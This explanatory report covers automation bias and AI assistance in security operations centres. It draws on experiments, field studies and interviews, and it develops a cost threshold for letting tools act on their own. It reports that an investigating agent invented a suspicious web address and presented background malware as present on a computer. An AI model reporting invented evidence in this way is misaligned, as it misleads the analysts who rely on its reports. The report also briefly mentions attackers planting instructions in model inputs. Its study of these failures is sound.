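*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) measured the bias more directly in an experiment that compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public on an identification task. The researchers looked only at easy items on which an AI system had given wrong advice. The cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Neither participants' background in AI nor their practice score made a clear difference.

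These rates are much lower than Bono's 46%, probably because the items were easy enough for participants to recognise wrong advice. The analysts in Bono's trial had a harder task, and without AI they misjudged about a third of the harmless emails. If difficulty explains the gap, wrong advice will do the most harm in hard cases, where analysts would like a second opinion.

### Code and malware

Reviewing code and reverse-engineering malware require more expertise than judging emails, and experiments that deliberately give participants wrong advice are harder to find in these fields. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who use a model to help them write code or work out what a program does.

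*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 47 students and professionals did security-related programming tasks. Those with access to an assistant built on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 wrote less secure code than those without it. Participants with security experience were less likely to trust the assistant's output and copy it, which suggests that knowing the subject gives some protection. However, the model is several generations old, and writing code with an assistant differs from checking a finding.

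In *Decompiling the Synergy*, researchers watched 24 novices and 24 experts spend a total of 109 hours *reverse engineering* two programs, which means working out what they did without the source code. Analysts use this method to understand malware. With a language model's help, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98% and matched the experts'. The researchers found harms as well as benefits, but they set out to study how people and models work together, not how often people accept a false claim.

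*REx86* (2025) was mainly designed to compare a specially trained model with the general model it was based on. Its 63 participants were undergraduates on a malware course. The study used specially written malware and a fictional country that had banned all mention of small mammals. The malware added a user account called "squirrellover" to the victim's computer.

None of this shows how often an experienced reviewer would accept a false vulnerability report or a bad patch because an AI tool recommended it. Curl's maintainers rejected most of the vulnerabilities that OSS Scanner reported in their code, so they evidently didn't accept its labels blindly. But they know that code unusually well, and nobody has counted how many wrong claims they accepted.

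### How much of the SOC literature is borrowed?

Many discussions of automation bias in SOCs rely on Tilbury and Flowerday's 2024 review, *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*. They searched four databases and analysed 48 articles on automation in security operations. They sorted the articles by what the tools do, such as ranking alerts or recommending a response, and by whether the writers wanted to keep people involved in decisions.

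The review usefully describes what researchers have built and what they worry about. It also proposes requirements for tools, including that analysts should know a tool's past reliability and its confidence in each recommendation. But a review of this kind doesn't estimate the size of an effect, so it can't show how many wrong verdicts analysts accept, or whether they would have made the same mistakes without AI.

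The review bases its account of the bias partly on older research from other fields, including a 1998 study of pilots in automated cockpits and general work on how people monitor machines. Security analysts probably behave somewhat like pilots, since both monitor systems that are usually right, but the size of the effect may be very different. Pilots rarely face thousands of false alarms a day, and normally nobody is trying to deceive them.

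### Evidence from medicine and aviation

The idea of automation bias and the names for its two forms come from aviation research. Acting on a wrong recommendation is a *commission error*, and missing a problem that the system didn't flag is an *omission error*.

Bono's experiment tested a case between the two, because the tool called the phishing email harmless but the analyst still had to open it and give an answer. When a SOC tool closes alerts by itself, nothing prompts the analyst to look at them. Omission errors may therefore be more common in practice than his 46% suggests.

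Medicine offers better measurements because researchers have been able to test working specialists. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The researchers did not plant the system's mistakes. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a genetic test.

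In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, the AI was wrong and so was an expert who had been right without it. This is the paper's "7% automation bias rate". In another 29 assessments, an expert replaced a wrong estimate with the AI's correct one.

The 560 assessments include every one made with AI, even those where the system was right or the expert had already been wrong, which could not have produced this kind of error. If, for example, the expert had been right and the AI wrong in 100 of them, the error rate among those 100 would be 38%. But some of the 38 estimates might have crossed the threshold on a second attempt without AI, since estimates of tumour cells vary a lot. The experiment had no repeat round without AI to show how many. So 7% could be too low as a measure of how often experts give in to wrong advice, and too high as a measure of how many errors the advice caused.

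More changes in verdict were harmful than helpful, yet the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. When there was no time limit, the mean error fell from about 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both can happen because the verdict depends on which side of a threshold the estimate falls, so an estimate can become more accurate without changing the verdict. The same could happen in security teams that act on severity scores above a certain value.

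Because the experts gave numbers, the researchers could also measure how far the advice pulled them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the pathologist's final estimate is 30%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1. They found an average of 0.51, so the experts gave the AI's estimates about as much weight as their own. The experts gave poor AI estimates less weight, but still moved towards them. Those with more experience relied on the AI less. The same measure would suit an experiment on severity scores, where analysts rarely accept or reject a tool's score outright.

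Half of the assessments had a ten-second limit. Harmful changes occurred in 19 of the 280 assessments with the limit and 19 of the 280 without it. In those cases, estimates missed the truth by about 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. The average weight of advice also rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the limit. A countdown is an imperfect substitute for a long queue, and 19 cases in each group are too few to rule out a change in frequency.

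Rosbach and colleagues report that earlier medical research found harmful changes in 6% to 11% of cases. They also cite a meta-analysis in which faulty decision-support systems raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. In Bono's trial, wrong "malicious" verdicts raised the error rate by about an eighth, while wrong "not malicious" verdicts nearly tripled it. The 26% medical average lies between these two results but would be a poor guide to either.

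### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore correct advice from tools. Psychologists call the general reluctance to use a machine's advice *algorithm aversion*. In Tariq and colleagues' experiment, participants who were wrong at first and then received correct advice ignored it in 14 of 42 cases. The pathologists seldom changed their first verdict to match the AI's, whether or not the AI was right.

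In Bono's trial too, analysts made more errors by not following the tool's correct verdicts than by following its wrong ones. The tool was right on 23 of the 25 emails in each queue, or 92%. Based on the trial's percentages, analysts without AI would have judged about 68% of the queue correctly, and analysts with the tool's verdicts about 83%. The analysts with the verdicts still did worse than the tool alone, as was usual in the studies Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed.

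Analysts who were given the AI's verdicts made about four mistakes per queue, about three of them by rejecting a correct verdict. Most of these rejections led to false alarms. Missed attacks came about equally from rejecting correct "malicious" verdicts and accepting wrong "not malicious" ones. A SOC that only trained its analysts to be more sceptical of the AI might therefore miss fewer attacks by accepting wrong verdicts but more by rejecting correct ones.

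How much people rely on AI seems to depend on how much they know about it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task with a national security setting. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to analysts, who all know something about automated tools. But it does suggest that a short introduction to AI could lead a sceptical analyst to rely on it too much.

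### When is it rational to defer?

An analyst who accepts a tool's verdict without checking it may be using her time well. *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) starts from the fact that SOCs adopt automated aids because they receive so many alerts. If analysts can't check everything, they have to accept some verdicts unchecked, and the useful question is whether they do so in the right cases.

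Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and reveals 80% of the tool's mistakes. If the tool is wrong on one alert in five, the analyst finds a mistake for about every hour of checking:

10 minutes / (0.2 × 0.8) = 62.5 minutes

If the tool is wrong on one alert in 50, the analyst needs more than ten hours to find each mistake. She might do more good by spending those hours on alerts that the tool couldn't classify, unless the mistakes are very harmful.

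Deferring can make sense even when she has looked at the evidence and disagrees. In Bono's trial, 5% of the emails labelled "not malicious" were phishing. Out of 1,000 such emails, 50 would be phishing, and analysts judging without AI would suspect about 42 of them. They would also suspect about 333 of the 950 harmless ones. So an analyst who finds one of these emails suspicious has only about an 11% chance of being right:

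42 / (42 + 333) ≈ 0.11

Bono gave analysts four points for identifying a phishing email and one for identifying a harmless email. An analyst who overruled the tool whenever she was suspicious would average 0.44 points per suspicious email, while one who followed it would average 0.89. Some of the 46% who missed the planted phishing email may therefore have been responding sensibly to the scoring. Overruling the tool on every suspicion would make sense only if missing an attack were at least eight times as bad as raising a false alarm. In many organisations it is far worse than that, because one stolen password can let an attacker into the whole network.

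The argument is stronger for some kinds of questions than for others. RSAC, which runs a large annual security conference, compared language models with 279 of its attendees on security knowledge questions. It concluded that models have nearly perfect recall, so an expert who has forgotten a technical detail can reasonably ask one. But recalling how an attack works is different from judging whether a particular alert is an attack.

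People also sometimes defer to AI without considering whether they should. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's errors less often when a correction took more effort. This might be a sensible way to save time if the errors were trivial. An analyst who has to justify overruling a tool in writing, but not agreeing with it, faces the same temptation to leave errors uncorrected when they are serious.

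Tilbury and Flowerday warn that people can lose their skills through over-reliance and may follow a tool even when other information contradicts it. They recommend checking the tool's performance regularly and training analysts in how it works, and they want experienced analysts to stay at the centre of the SOC.

Regular appraisal matters because a rational policy can quickly go out of date. If attackers learned to write phishing emails that the tool labels harmless, the share of phishing among emails with that label might rise from 5% to 20%. An analyst's suspicions about those emails would then be right about 37% of the time instead of 11%, and under Bono's points system she should start overruling the tool. But the tool's verdicts would look the same to her, so she would probably keep deferring to it unless someone had measured the change.

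## How do analysts use and check AI at work?

Analysts in a working SOC can choose what to ask an AI tool and how closely to check its answers, whereas in experiments the researchers decide what advice people see. Analysts seem to use AI mostly to explain technical details, gather evidence and write reports, and usually make the final decision themselves. In the one SOC where researchers compared an AI tool's verdicts with the analysts' own, analysts who overruled the tool nearly always rated the alert as less serious than the tool had, but nobody measured whether they missed attacks as a result.

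### What analysts ask a chatbot

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors and defends other organisations' systems. The analysts could use GPT-4 through a web page whenever they liked, and they sent it 3,090 usable queries between May 2023 and March 2024.

About 31% of the queries were about commands. Attackers often control a computer through long, cryptic lines of text, and analysts pasted such lines into the chat to ask what the commands did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing (for example, "make this better"), and 11% were about code, scripts or search patterns.

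Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of their queries. Among the 950 queries about commands, the share was 3%, all from seven analysts. According to *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a press release from CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the research, analysts preferred to receive evidence and decide for themselves.

That may be true, but the researchers inferred it from the queries and didn't interview the analysts. The set-up also gave analysts little reason to ask for a verdict, because GPT-4 had no connection to the SOC's systems and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data. Without information about who ran a command, or why, a model often can't determine whether it was part of an attack.

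The 4% also understates how much the model could influence a verdict. When analysts asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested what to do next. One answer described a command as an attempt to log in to an account without a password, which gives an analyst much of a verdict they didn't ask for.

One analyst sent the chatbot about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts used it only lightly. Thirteen stopped using it after a month or two. Nine of them had shown no sign of frustration, but one of the others gave up after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request. Two other analysts kept using it for months after running into apparent errors.

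The analysts may have learned which questions GPT-4 answers well, or they may have trusted it too much. Singh and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they didn't measure whether GPT-4's answers were right or whether the analysts' decisions improved. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data, including the analysts' own accounts.

### An assistant that investigates alerts

An agent can do more of an analyst's job than this chatbot could, because it can search the SOC's own systems. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes an agent called the Companion, which two doctoral students built while working as tier-1 analysts in a large university's SOC. They spent 14 months there, and other experienced analysts had access to the Companion for the last four.

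An analyst gives the Companion a ticket, which records an alert and its investigation. The Companion searches the network logs, identifies the device and its owner, looks up outside addresses in databases of known threats, and drafts a report. It can only read data, so its mistakes can't lock an account or change a system. The analyst edits the draft and remains responsible for the decision.

The researchers examined 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom handled 100 of them. The analysts kept at least part of the draft's text in 91% of tickets, but they agreed with its verdict in only 67% and deleted its recommended action in 34 tickets.

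| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

The analysts disagreed with the Companion on 36 tickets, and on 34 of these they chose the less serious verdict. They often had good reasons. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed as benign came from a single rule, which flags the use of a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Analysts knew that students at the university often have ordinary reasons to use this service. In another ticket, the alert linked to a page about a piece of malware as background, and the Companion reported the malware as though it were on the computer.

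The researchers think these corrections ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. The corrections show that analysts caught false alarms, but they are much weaker evidence that analysts catch attacks the AI misses. The analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts. These may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody judged the tickets independently. In Bono's phishing experiment, wrong "not malicious" verdicts led analysts to miss attacks.

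Analysts ran only three tickets through the Companion in the first four weeks, and one analyst insisted on repeating its lookups by hand. Its drafts gave the results as text, which a model can make up. The researchers then changed the software to add a screenshot of each page it consulted. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of the next 105 tickets, and in the last four weeks they used the Companion for nearly half of the SOC's tickets.

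A screenshot shows that a lookup took place and what it returned, but not whether the Companion looked in the right place or drew the right conclusion. In the malware ticket, for example, the Companion had looked up the malware in a genuine database, but this evidence was irrelevant.

Analysts seldom questioned the Companion, sending it a follow-up message on 17 of the 108 tickets. On one of these, an analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from, and the Companion had invented it. The draft gave no sign of this, although the researchers found no other invented details in the records. Missing information was a more common problem. On 12 tickets, the Companion's searches found nothing and the analyst had to add details such as the device or user.

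Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's standing instructions, including the order of its searches and the layout of its reports. The median similarity between its drafts and the analysts' final reports was 98% when they had done so, compared with 70% under the original instructions. The researchers conclude that analysts trust a tool more when they can shape it. But the drafts may have looked more like what those analysts would have written, and the keenest users may have been the ones who wrote their own instructions.

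### Tools built inside a company

Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, took a similar approach at a multinational company. Two doctoral students spent six months working remotely with its security staff and built three tools with them. (Two researchers worked on both this project and the Companion, so the studies aren't fully independent.)

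One tool wrote queries for searching the company's security logs. The students first gave it examples from the website of the company's security supplier, and it produced queries with generic or invented values. Analysts said it disrupted their work. They used it more after the students added a box for pasting in logs and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute their own queries. Collecting the queries took a while because the analysts were already busy.

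Another tool looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the company's monitoring system and drafted emails to their owners. To be really useful, it had to fetch the data itself, but the students' original proposal to the company's AI governance team hadn't covered this, and further discussions didn't lead to approval. Analysts kept using the tool but had to supply the data by hand. It was also slow because the students could get only part of a graphics processor to run it on.

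The last tool turned the records of an incident into a report on what had caused it. The students had few past reports to use as examples, since the company wrote them only for serious incidents. A new recruit still used the tool regularly to decide how to approach an investigation, and said it saved a lot of time.

Analysts treated the tools' output as provisional. They checked whether they could understand it, whether similar questions gave similar answers, and whether using it saved more work than it created. But Hahn and colleagues rely on observation and analysts' comments, and don't report how often people used the tools or how often the output was wrong.

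### What practitioners worry about

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* covers many more workplaces. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the researchers interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. They chose only people who had used language models. The practitioners' answers are perceptions, as the researchers didn't watch anyone work or measure any tool's accuracy.

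Many participants used models to write reports, summarise news about threats or understand unfamiliar systems. Most didn't want a model to make the central decisions, such as whether an alert was a real attack. One manager said a model kept flagging nightly backups as data theft, because it detected large encrypted transfers at night and had no information that they were routine.

The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said that it had automated part of its response to certain alerts, such as those triggered when an account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. One analyst thought that a delay was riskier than a mistake, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another thought that automatic responses were too risky.

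The researchers asked participants to rate five risks: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance highest, mainly because they expected it to lead to missed attacks. Because the researchers chose the list, these risks may have seemed more important than others. Many participants also raised a risk that wasn't on the list, that attackers would plant instructions in what a model reads.

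Participants named seven human factors that contribute to over-reliance:

- **Lack of expertise:** analysts who know less about a subject trust automated suggestions more.
- **Familiarisation:** constant use makes people less able to check for themselves.
- **Normalisation:** as trust grows, people gradually stop questioning the output.
- **Time pressure:** accepting an answer is a shortcut when there is too much to do.
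- **Burnout and fatigue:** tired people have less energy for critical thinking.
- **Presentation bias:** a model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer.
- **Identification:** people feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI system.

Experiments offer some support for this list. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, for instance, pathologists with less experience relied on AI more, and a time limit led people to give its estimates more weight.

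One manager described how several of these factors might combine. People find that a model works well in everyday life, so they begin to trust it at work too. One day they skip the review because that's easier, and then "they skip it again and again". Eventually the model makes decisions that nobody agreed to hand over to it.

The study presents this as a warning about the future, not as something the manager had seen. But a few participants admitted they didn't always check a model's output. The real number may be higher, since security professionals have good reason not to admit this.

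Participants also recommended safeguards that they mostly hadn't put in place:

| Safeguard | What participants recommended | What they reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| Having the model retrieve relevant documents before it answers | Suggested in nearly all interviews | One participant used it |
| Training a model further on security data | Suggested as a remedy for several risks | Nobody had done it |
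| Running models on the organisation's own computers | Almost all thought it would largely prevent data leaks | 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services |
| Rules about which data staff may enter | Widely recommended | At one company, staff emailed data to private accounts to get around the rules |
| Human review of the output | Most insisted on it | Usually described as normal practice, though a few didn't always do it |

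A SOC that uses a commercial service may still protect sensitive data by keeping it out of the service. Some of the other safeguards require money or expertise that participants said they lacked, so human review is the main protection in many of these SOCs. Over-reliance on AI, the risk that participants rated highest, would weaken that review.

A majority thought that a model should err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to a person. The university's Companion did roughly this, labelling many harmless alerts uncertain or malicious. The university's analysts removed the tool's stated uncertainty from 26 reports. Most of those corrections were probably right, but a cautious tool prevents missed attacks only if analysts keep taking its warnings seriously.

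Many participants wanted to adopt AI despite their concerns, because they felt they had to keep up with attackers and competitors. They also tended to blame bad output on their own organisations, which often couldn't supply a model with the right data. The researchers note that the participants may be wrong about the cause, since they are experts in security operations, not in language models.

### Does AI make analysts faster?

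Several studies have found that AI saves analysts time, but companies that sell the tools funded most of the studies. Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its assistant, Security Copilot, with experienced security professionals. Edelman, Bono and colleagues reported in a January 2024 white paper that those with the assistant worked 22% faster and were 7% more accurate.

Bono and Xu then looked at organisations that had adopted the assistant in their daily work. Adoption was associated with a fall of about 30% in the average time to resolve an incident. However, the organisations had chosen to adopt the assistant and might have been improving in other ways at the same time. Bono and Xu say their data can't establish that the assistant caused the fall.

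The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tested 148 professionals in a study commissioned by Dropzone, which sells an agent that investigates alerts. Participants who used the agent finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate, depending on the alert.

| Study | Comparison | Reported benefit | Who paid | Deliberately wrong AI output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Copilot trial | Professionals with and without the assistant | 22% faster, 7% more accurate | Microsoft | No |
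| Security Copilot in live operations | Organisations with and without the assistant | About 30% less time per incident | Microsoft | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance study | Professionals with and without an agent | 45–61% faster, 22–29% more accurate | Dropzone | No |
| *It is Not Yet Another Tool* | Logged times against analysts' estimates of manual work | 30–50% less time per ticket | US public research funds | No |

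The trial is the best evidence that an assistant can cause an improvement, because the assistant was assigned at random. The live study is closer to real work, but its results could have other explanations. The Dropzone study shows the largest gains, but two alerts are a small sample of what a SOC receives, and the vendor had an interest in the outcome.

The estimate for the Companion has no commercial sponsor behind it, but it is less solid than it looks. The SOC had no record of how long tickets took by hand, so the researchers asked the analysts:

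| Analyst | Estimated time by hand | Median time with the Companion |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 10–20 minutes | 9.9 minutes |
| A3 | About 15 minutes for a usual ticket | 7.6 minutes |
| A5 | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | 20.6 minutes |

For A3, the saving would be:

1 − 7.6/15 ≈ 49%

A2's time savings could be anywhere from about 1% to 50%. A5 saved time only if most of the tickets were complex. All three analysts said that the Companion saved them time, and the claimed savings of 30% to 50% rest partly on those comments. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, and may have picked those it handled well. But the logged times include interruptions, so the real savings could be larger.

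None of these studies shows whether analysts saved time partly by checking less. Suppose a ticket normally takes 15 minutes, including five to verify the evidence. An analyst who stops verifying will finish in a third less time, even if the tool doesn't speed up the rest of her work. Her accuracy will suffer only when the tool is wrong, so a study has to include such cases to detect the problem.

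The benefit of AI is probably easiest to check when analysts use it for writing. Hahn and colleagues describe an experiment by Kramer and colleagues in which 18 analysts worked on summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the model worked together, the summaries became more readable and consistent, and took the analysts less effort. An analyst who has just investigated an incident can correct a draft quickly because she already knows the facts, an advantage she lacks when the tool did the investigating.

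One analyst in the university SOC also valued the Companion for taking over the "boring procedural tasks", which left more time to examine each ticket in depth. If analysts use AI this way, their work may improve while the time per ticket hardly changes. A SOC that judges a tool only by speed would miss the improvement and might even discourage this use.

### What do surveys of practitioners ask?

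Surveys of AI in SOCs can appear to contradict each other because they measure different things. The SANS Institute's 2026 survey of 536 respondents covered what SOCs use, so Crowley's 79% figure for AI use refers to organisations, not analysts. A SOC counts as a user even if only one analyst occasionally opens a chatbot, and the survey's broad AI category also includes detectors that predate language models.

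Tilbury and Flowerday asked 720 analysts how they would like to divide work between people and automation. The analysts preferred fully manual or fully automated handling to a mix of the two. This seems to conflict with the interviews in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, in which most participants wanted a model to assist a person.

The two results may be compatible. A person can want full automation for routine alerts and full control over serious ones, and the interviews concentrated on decisions with serious consequences. Analysts might also reasonably dislike sharing work with AI if it gives them more to do and they still get blamed for mistakes. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* points out that using AI is pointless if checking its answer takes longer than doing the job by hand.

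Preferences are also a poor guide to what people will do. Analysts at the university avoided the Companion until its evidence became easier to check, and then some used it constantly. A survey in the Companion's first month would have found little enthusiasm for a mixed arrangement that the same people later adopted. Preferences also don't show which arrangement catches the most attacks, and none of these surveys tried to measure that.

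### Are analysts losing their skills?

There is little direct evidence from SOCs that analysts lose skills as they hand over more work to AI, though many people expect it. One analyst interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* compared the problem to the decline in map-reading since satellite navigation, and expected it to get worse until SOCs had a generation of staff who couldn't work without AI. This is a forecast, as is Tilbury and Flowerday's warning about over-reliance.

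There is better evidence that some analysts have come to depend on their tools. Near the end of the university study, one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." When it was down for maintenance, three analysts asked when it would be back. But depending on the tool doesn't mean they have lost the skill to work without it.

To measure a loss, researchers would have to test analysts without AI, both before they start using it and months later, and compare them with analysts who have never used it. None of the field studies did this. The Companion study could have made a rough substitute by comparing analysts' work during the Companion's maintenance periods with their work before it arrived, but it doesn't report such a comparison.

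Some practitioners think AI helps people learn. The large company that automated part of its alert response also uses a model to train new staff, and its security chief said they now settle in much faster. At eSentire, a few of the longer conversations with GPT-4 were about learning something, such as how authentication works. The new recruit in Hahn and colleagues' study thought the root-cause tool could help train others. These are impressions too, and nobody tested what the learners could do afterwards.

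The effect probably depends on how experienced analysts are when they start using AI. An experienced analyst who stops writing her own queries may become slower at it but will still recognise a query that makes no sense, while a beginner who has never written one may not. Some interview participants thought that models helped junior staff most, but that only experts could reliably spot the models' errors.

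The university's managers avoided the problem by offering the Companion only to experienced analysts. Most of the SOC's staff are students who stay for one or two years, and they gain experience by investigating tickets themselves. If the Companion took over most of the tickets, new students would have fewer chances to gain the experience needed to check it.

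## How should decisions be divided between analyst and machine?

An AI tool should act by itself when waiting for an analyst would probably do more harm than a mistake, and ask first when a mistake would do more harm. A SOC might let a tool lock an employee's account immediately but require approval before it disconnects a server. Asking first only helps if someone has time to judge each request, and there are signs that people look less closely at requests as they get used to them.

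### Four arrangements

Suppose a security tool raises two alerts at 2 a.m. In the first, an employee's account has logged in from two distant countries within ten minutes, and the tool proposes locking the account. In the second, a server that runs an online shop has begun sending data to an unfamiliar address, and the tool proposes disconnecting the server. Either alert could be the result of an attack or have a harmless explanation.

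| Arrangement | The account | The server |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action: the tool waits until an analyst agrees | An intruder keeps the account until someone answers | The shop stays open while an analyst finds out whether the transfer is a new backup |
| Action with a veto: the tool announces what it will do and acts after five minutes unless an analyst stops it | An intruder has five more minutes | An analyst who sees the message in time can prevent a needless outage |
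| Audit afterwards: the tool acts at once and an analyst reviews its actions later | An intruder loses access in seconds, but a mistake locks the employee out until the morning review | A mistake closes the shop until the morning review |
| Full automation: the tool acts at once and nobody routinely reviews its actions | After a mistake, the employee has to ask for help | A mistake closes the shop until someone notices that orders have stopped |

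Approval and a veto both let an analyst overrule the tool, but if nobody answers, a tool that needs approval waits while the attack continues, whereas a tool subject to a veto acts. In a SOC with no night shift, requiring approval therefore means the tool does nothing until morning, and allowing a veto means analysts can only audit its overnight actions afterwards.

Auditing can reveal a pattern of mistakes, though it can't prevent a particular one. An analyst who approves lockouts one at a time may not notice that the tool proposes one for everyone who travels for work. She would probably see the pattern if she reviewed a week's locked accounts together.

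In this example, auditing suits locking the account, because unlocking it takes a minute. Approval suits the server, as long as someone is on duty to give it. While the tool waits for approval, it could also take a smaller step, such as blocking the unfamiliar address and leaving the shop open.

### When should a tool act without waiting?

Let *p* be the probability that the case is an attack, *L* the loss avoided by acting now instead of waiting for an analyst, and *C* the cost of acting by mistake. Acting now saves *L* if there is an attack and costs *C* if there isn't. On average it is worthwhile when:

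pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the tool should act when:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose isolating a harmless laptop costs $500 in lost work, and isolating an infected one immediately prevents $50,000 of damage. The threshold is 500/50,500, or about 1%. If disconnecting a healthy production server costs $200,000 and disconnecting a compromised one saves $50,000, the threshold is 200,000/250,000, or 80%.

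A detector can be accurate enough to justify one of these actions but not the other. The detector in the earlier base-rate example raised about 109 alarms, of which nine were real. If each alarm concerned a different laptop, isolating all the laptops would prevent $450,000 of damage, and the mistaken isolations would cost about $50,000. If each alarm concerned a different production server, the mistaken isolations would cost about $20 million.

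*L* has to be a net figure, because disconnecting a server is disruptive even when the attack is real. *L* also depends on how soon an analyst would respond. If someone could examine the laptop within five minutes, acting immediately might save only $1,000, and the threshold would rise to 33%. A tool may therefore need stronger evidence before acting during office hours than at night.

Acting on an important system doesn't always require stronger evidence. Locking an administrator's account by mistake might cost $20,000, far more than locking an ordinary one. But an attacker who controls that account might do $500,000 of damage before anyone responds, so locking it is still worthwhile if the probability that it has been compromised is above about 4%.

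Being able to reverse an action mainly reduces *C*, which is roughly:

C = cost per hour × hours until someone reverses the action + lasting damage

If an outage costs $20,000 an hour and lasts ten hours, *C* is $200,000. If an analyst reconnects the server after half an hour, *C* is $10,000 and the threshold falls from 80% to about 17%. A SOC may gain more from a quick way to undo mistakes than from a slightly better detector. But this only helps if someone notices the mistake, so a reversible action may still be costly under full automation. Some actions, such as wiping a machine, can't be reversed.

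The rule also depends on reliable probabilities. Suppose the tool gives a 90% probability of attack for each server in a group, but only 60% of them are really under attack. On average, disconnecting a server saves $30,000 and costs $80,000, a net loss of $50,000. The same error would hardly matter for laptops, where 60% is still far above the threshold. A language model's stated confidence may not be a reliable probability, so someone has to compare it with real outcomes before the tool acts on it.

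The calculation treats each case separately, which can be a mistake when many actions happen together. Isolating one hospital laptop is a nuisance, but isolating 100 might close a ward. An attacker who knew that foreign logins trigger a lock could use the tool to lock out a whole department. A limit on automatic actions per hour would reduce both risks. Legal duties may require human oversight of some decisions regardless of the calculation.

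### What security managers would delegate

Security managers seem to weigh similar things, though less formally. For *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts from 23 organisations, most of them in senior management, about how much they would let AI do. The experts considered whether the task suited a machine, how urgent it was, how far they trusted the tool, how likely it was to make mistakes, how much harm a mistake could do, and whether they could reverse it. When an attack would be costly and the response was reversible, they preferred a tool that acted too soon to one that delayed.

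Most of these factors fit into the threshold rule. Urgency affects *L*, while the harm from a mistake and the ability to reverse it affect *C*. Trust matters only as a reason to believe the tool's estimate of *p*. Roch and colleagues' framework doesn't assign weights to the factors, so two managers could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same server.

The researchers also asked the experts about five levels of automation, from advice to full automation. The experts wanted to approve responses to major incidents, including isolating machines. They would let a tool configure firewalls and tell them afterwards. They wanted at least a veto over actions that were hard to reverse, but found the veto level difficult to understand or apply. Their doubt may be sensible, since a veto is a weak safeguard against an irreversible action if the analyst might miss the message.

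Some of their choices are debatable. They gave assigning and checking user privileges as an example of a task to automate fully, but a tool that gave the wrong person administrator rights could cause serious harm. The interviews ended in January 2024, and many of the experts were imagining tools that they had never used.

### Can a formula set the level of autonomy?

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of automation, based on a standard for self-driving cars. At Level 0, analysts do everything by hand. At Level 1, the tool ranks alerts and recommends actions. At Level 2, it prepares a response but waits for approval before critical steps, such as isolating an important server. At Level 3, it carries out defined tasks while analysts supervise and handle unusual cases. At Level 4, it manages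 whole incidents and analysts audit it from time to time.

The levels don't line up with those in the interviews:

| What the tool may do | Mohsin and colleagues | Roch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Level 0 | Not included |
| Give advice | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Act after approval | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Act unless someone stops it | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Act and then report | Level 3 | Level 4 |
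| Act without reporting each action | Level 4 | Level 5 |

A SOC that buys a "Level 4" tool therefore needs to ask what it does when nobody responds.

Mohsin and colleagues also express their framework in formulas, in which every quantity is meant to lie between 0 and 1. Trust, *T*, depends on how well the tool explains itself (*E*), its past performance (*P*) and its uncertainty (*U*):

T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U)

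The three weights add up to 1. Autonomy, *A*, rises with trust and falls with the task's complexity and risk:

A = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − T)

Human involvement, *H*, is whatever remains:

H = 1 − A

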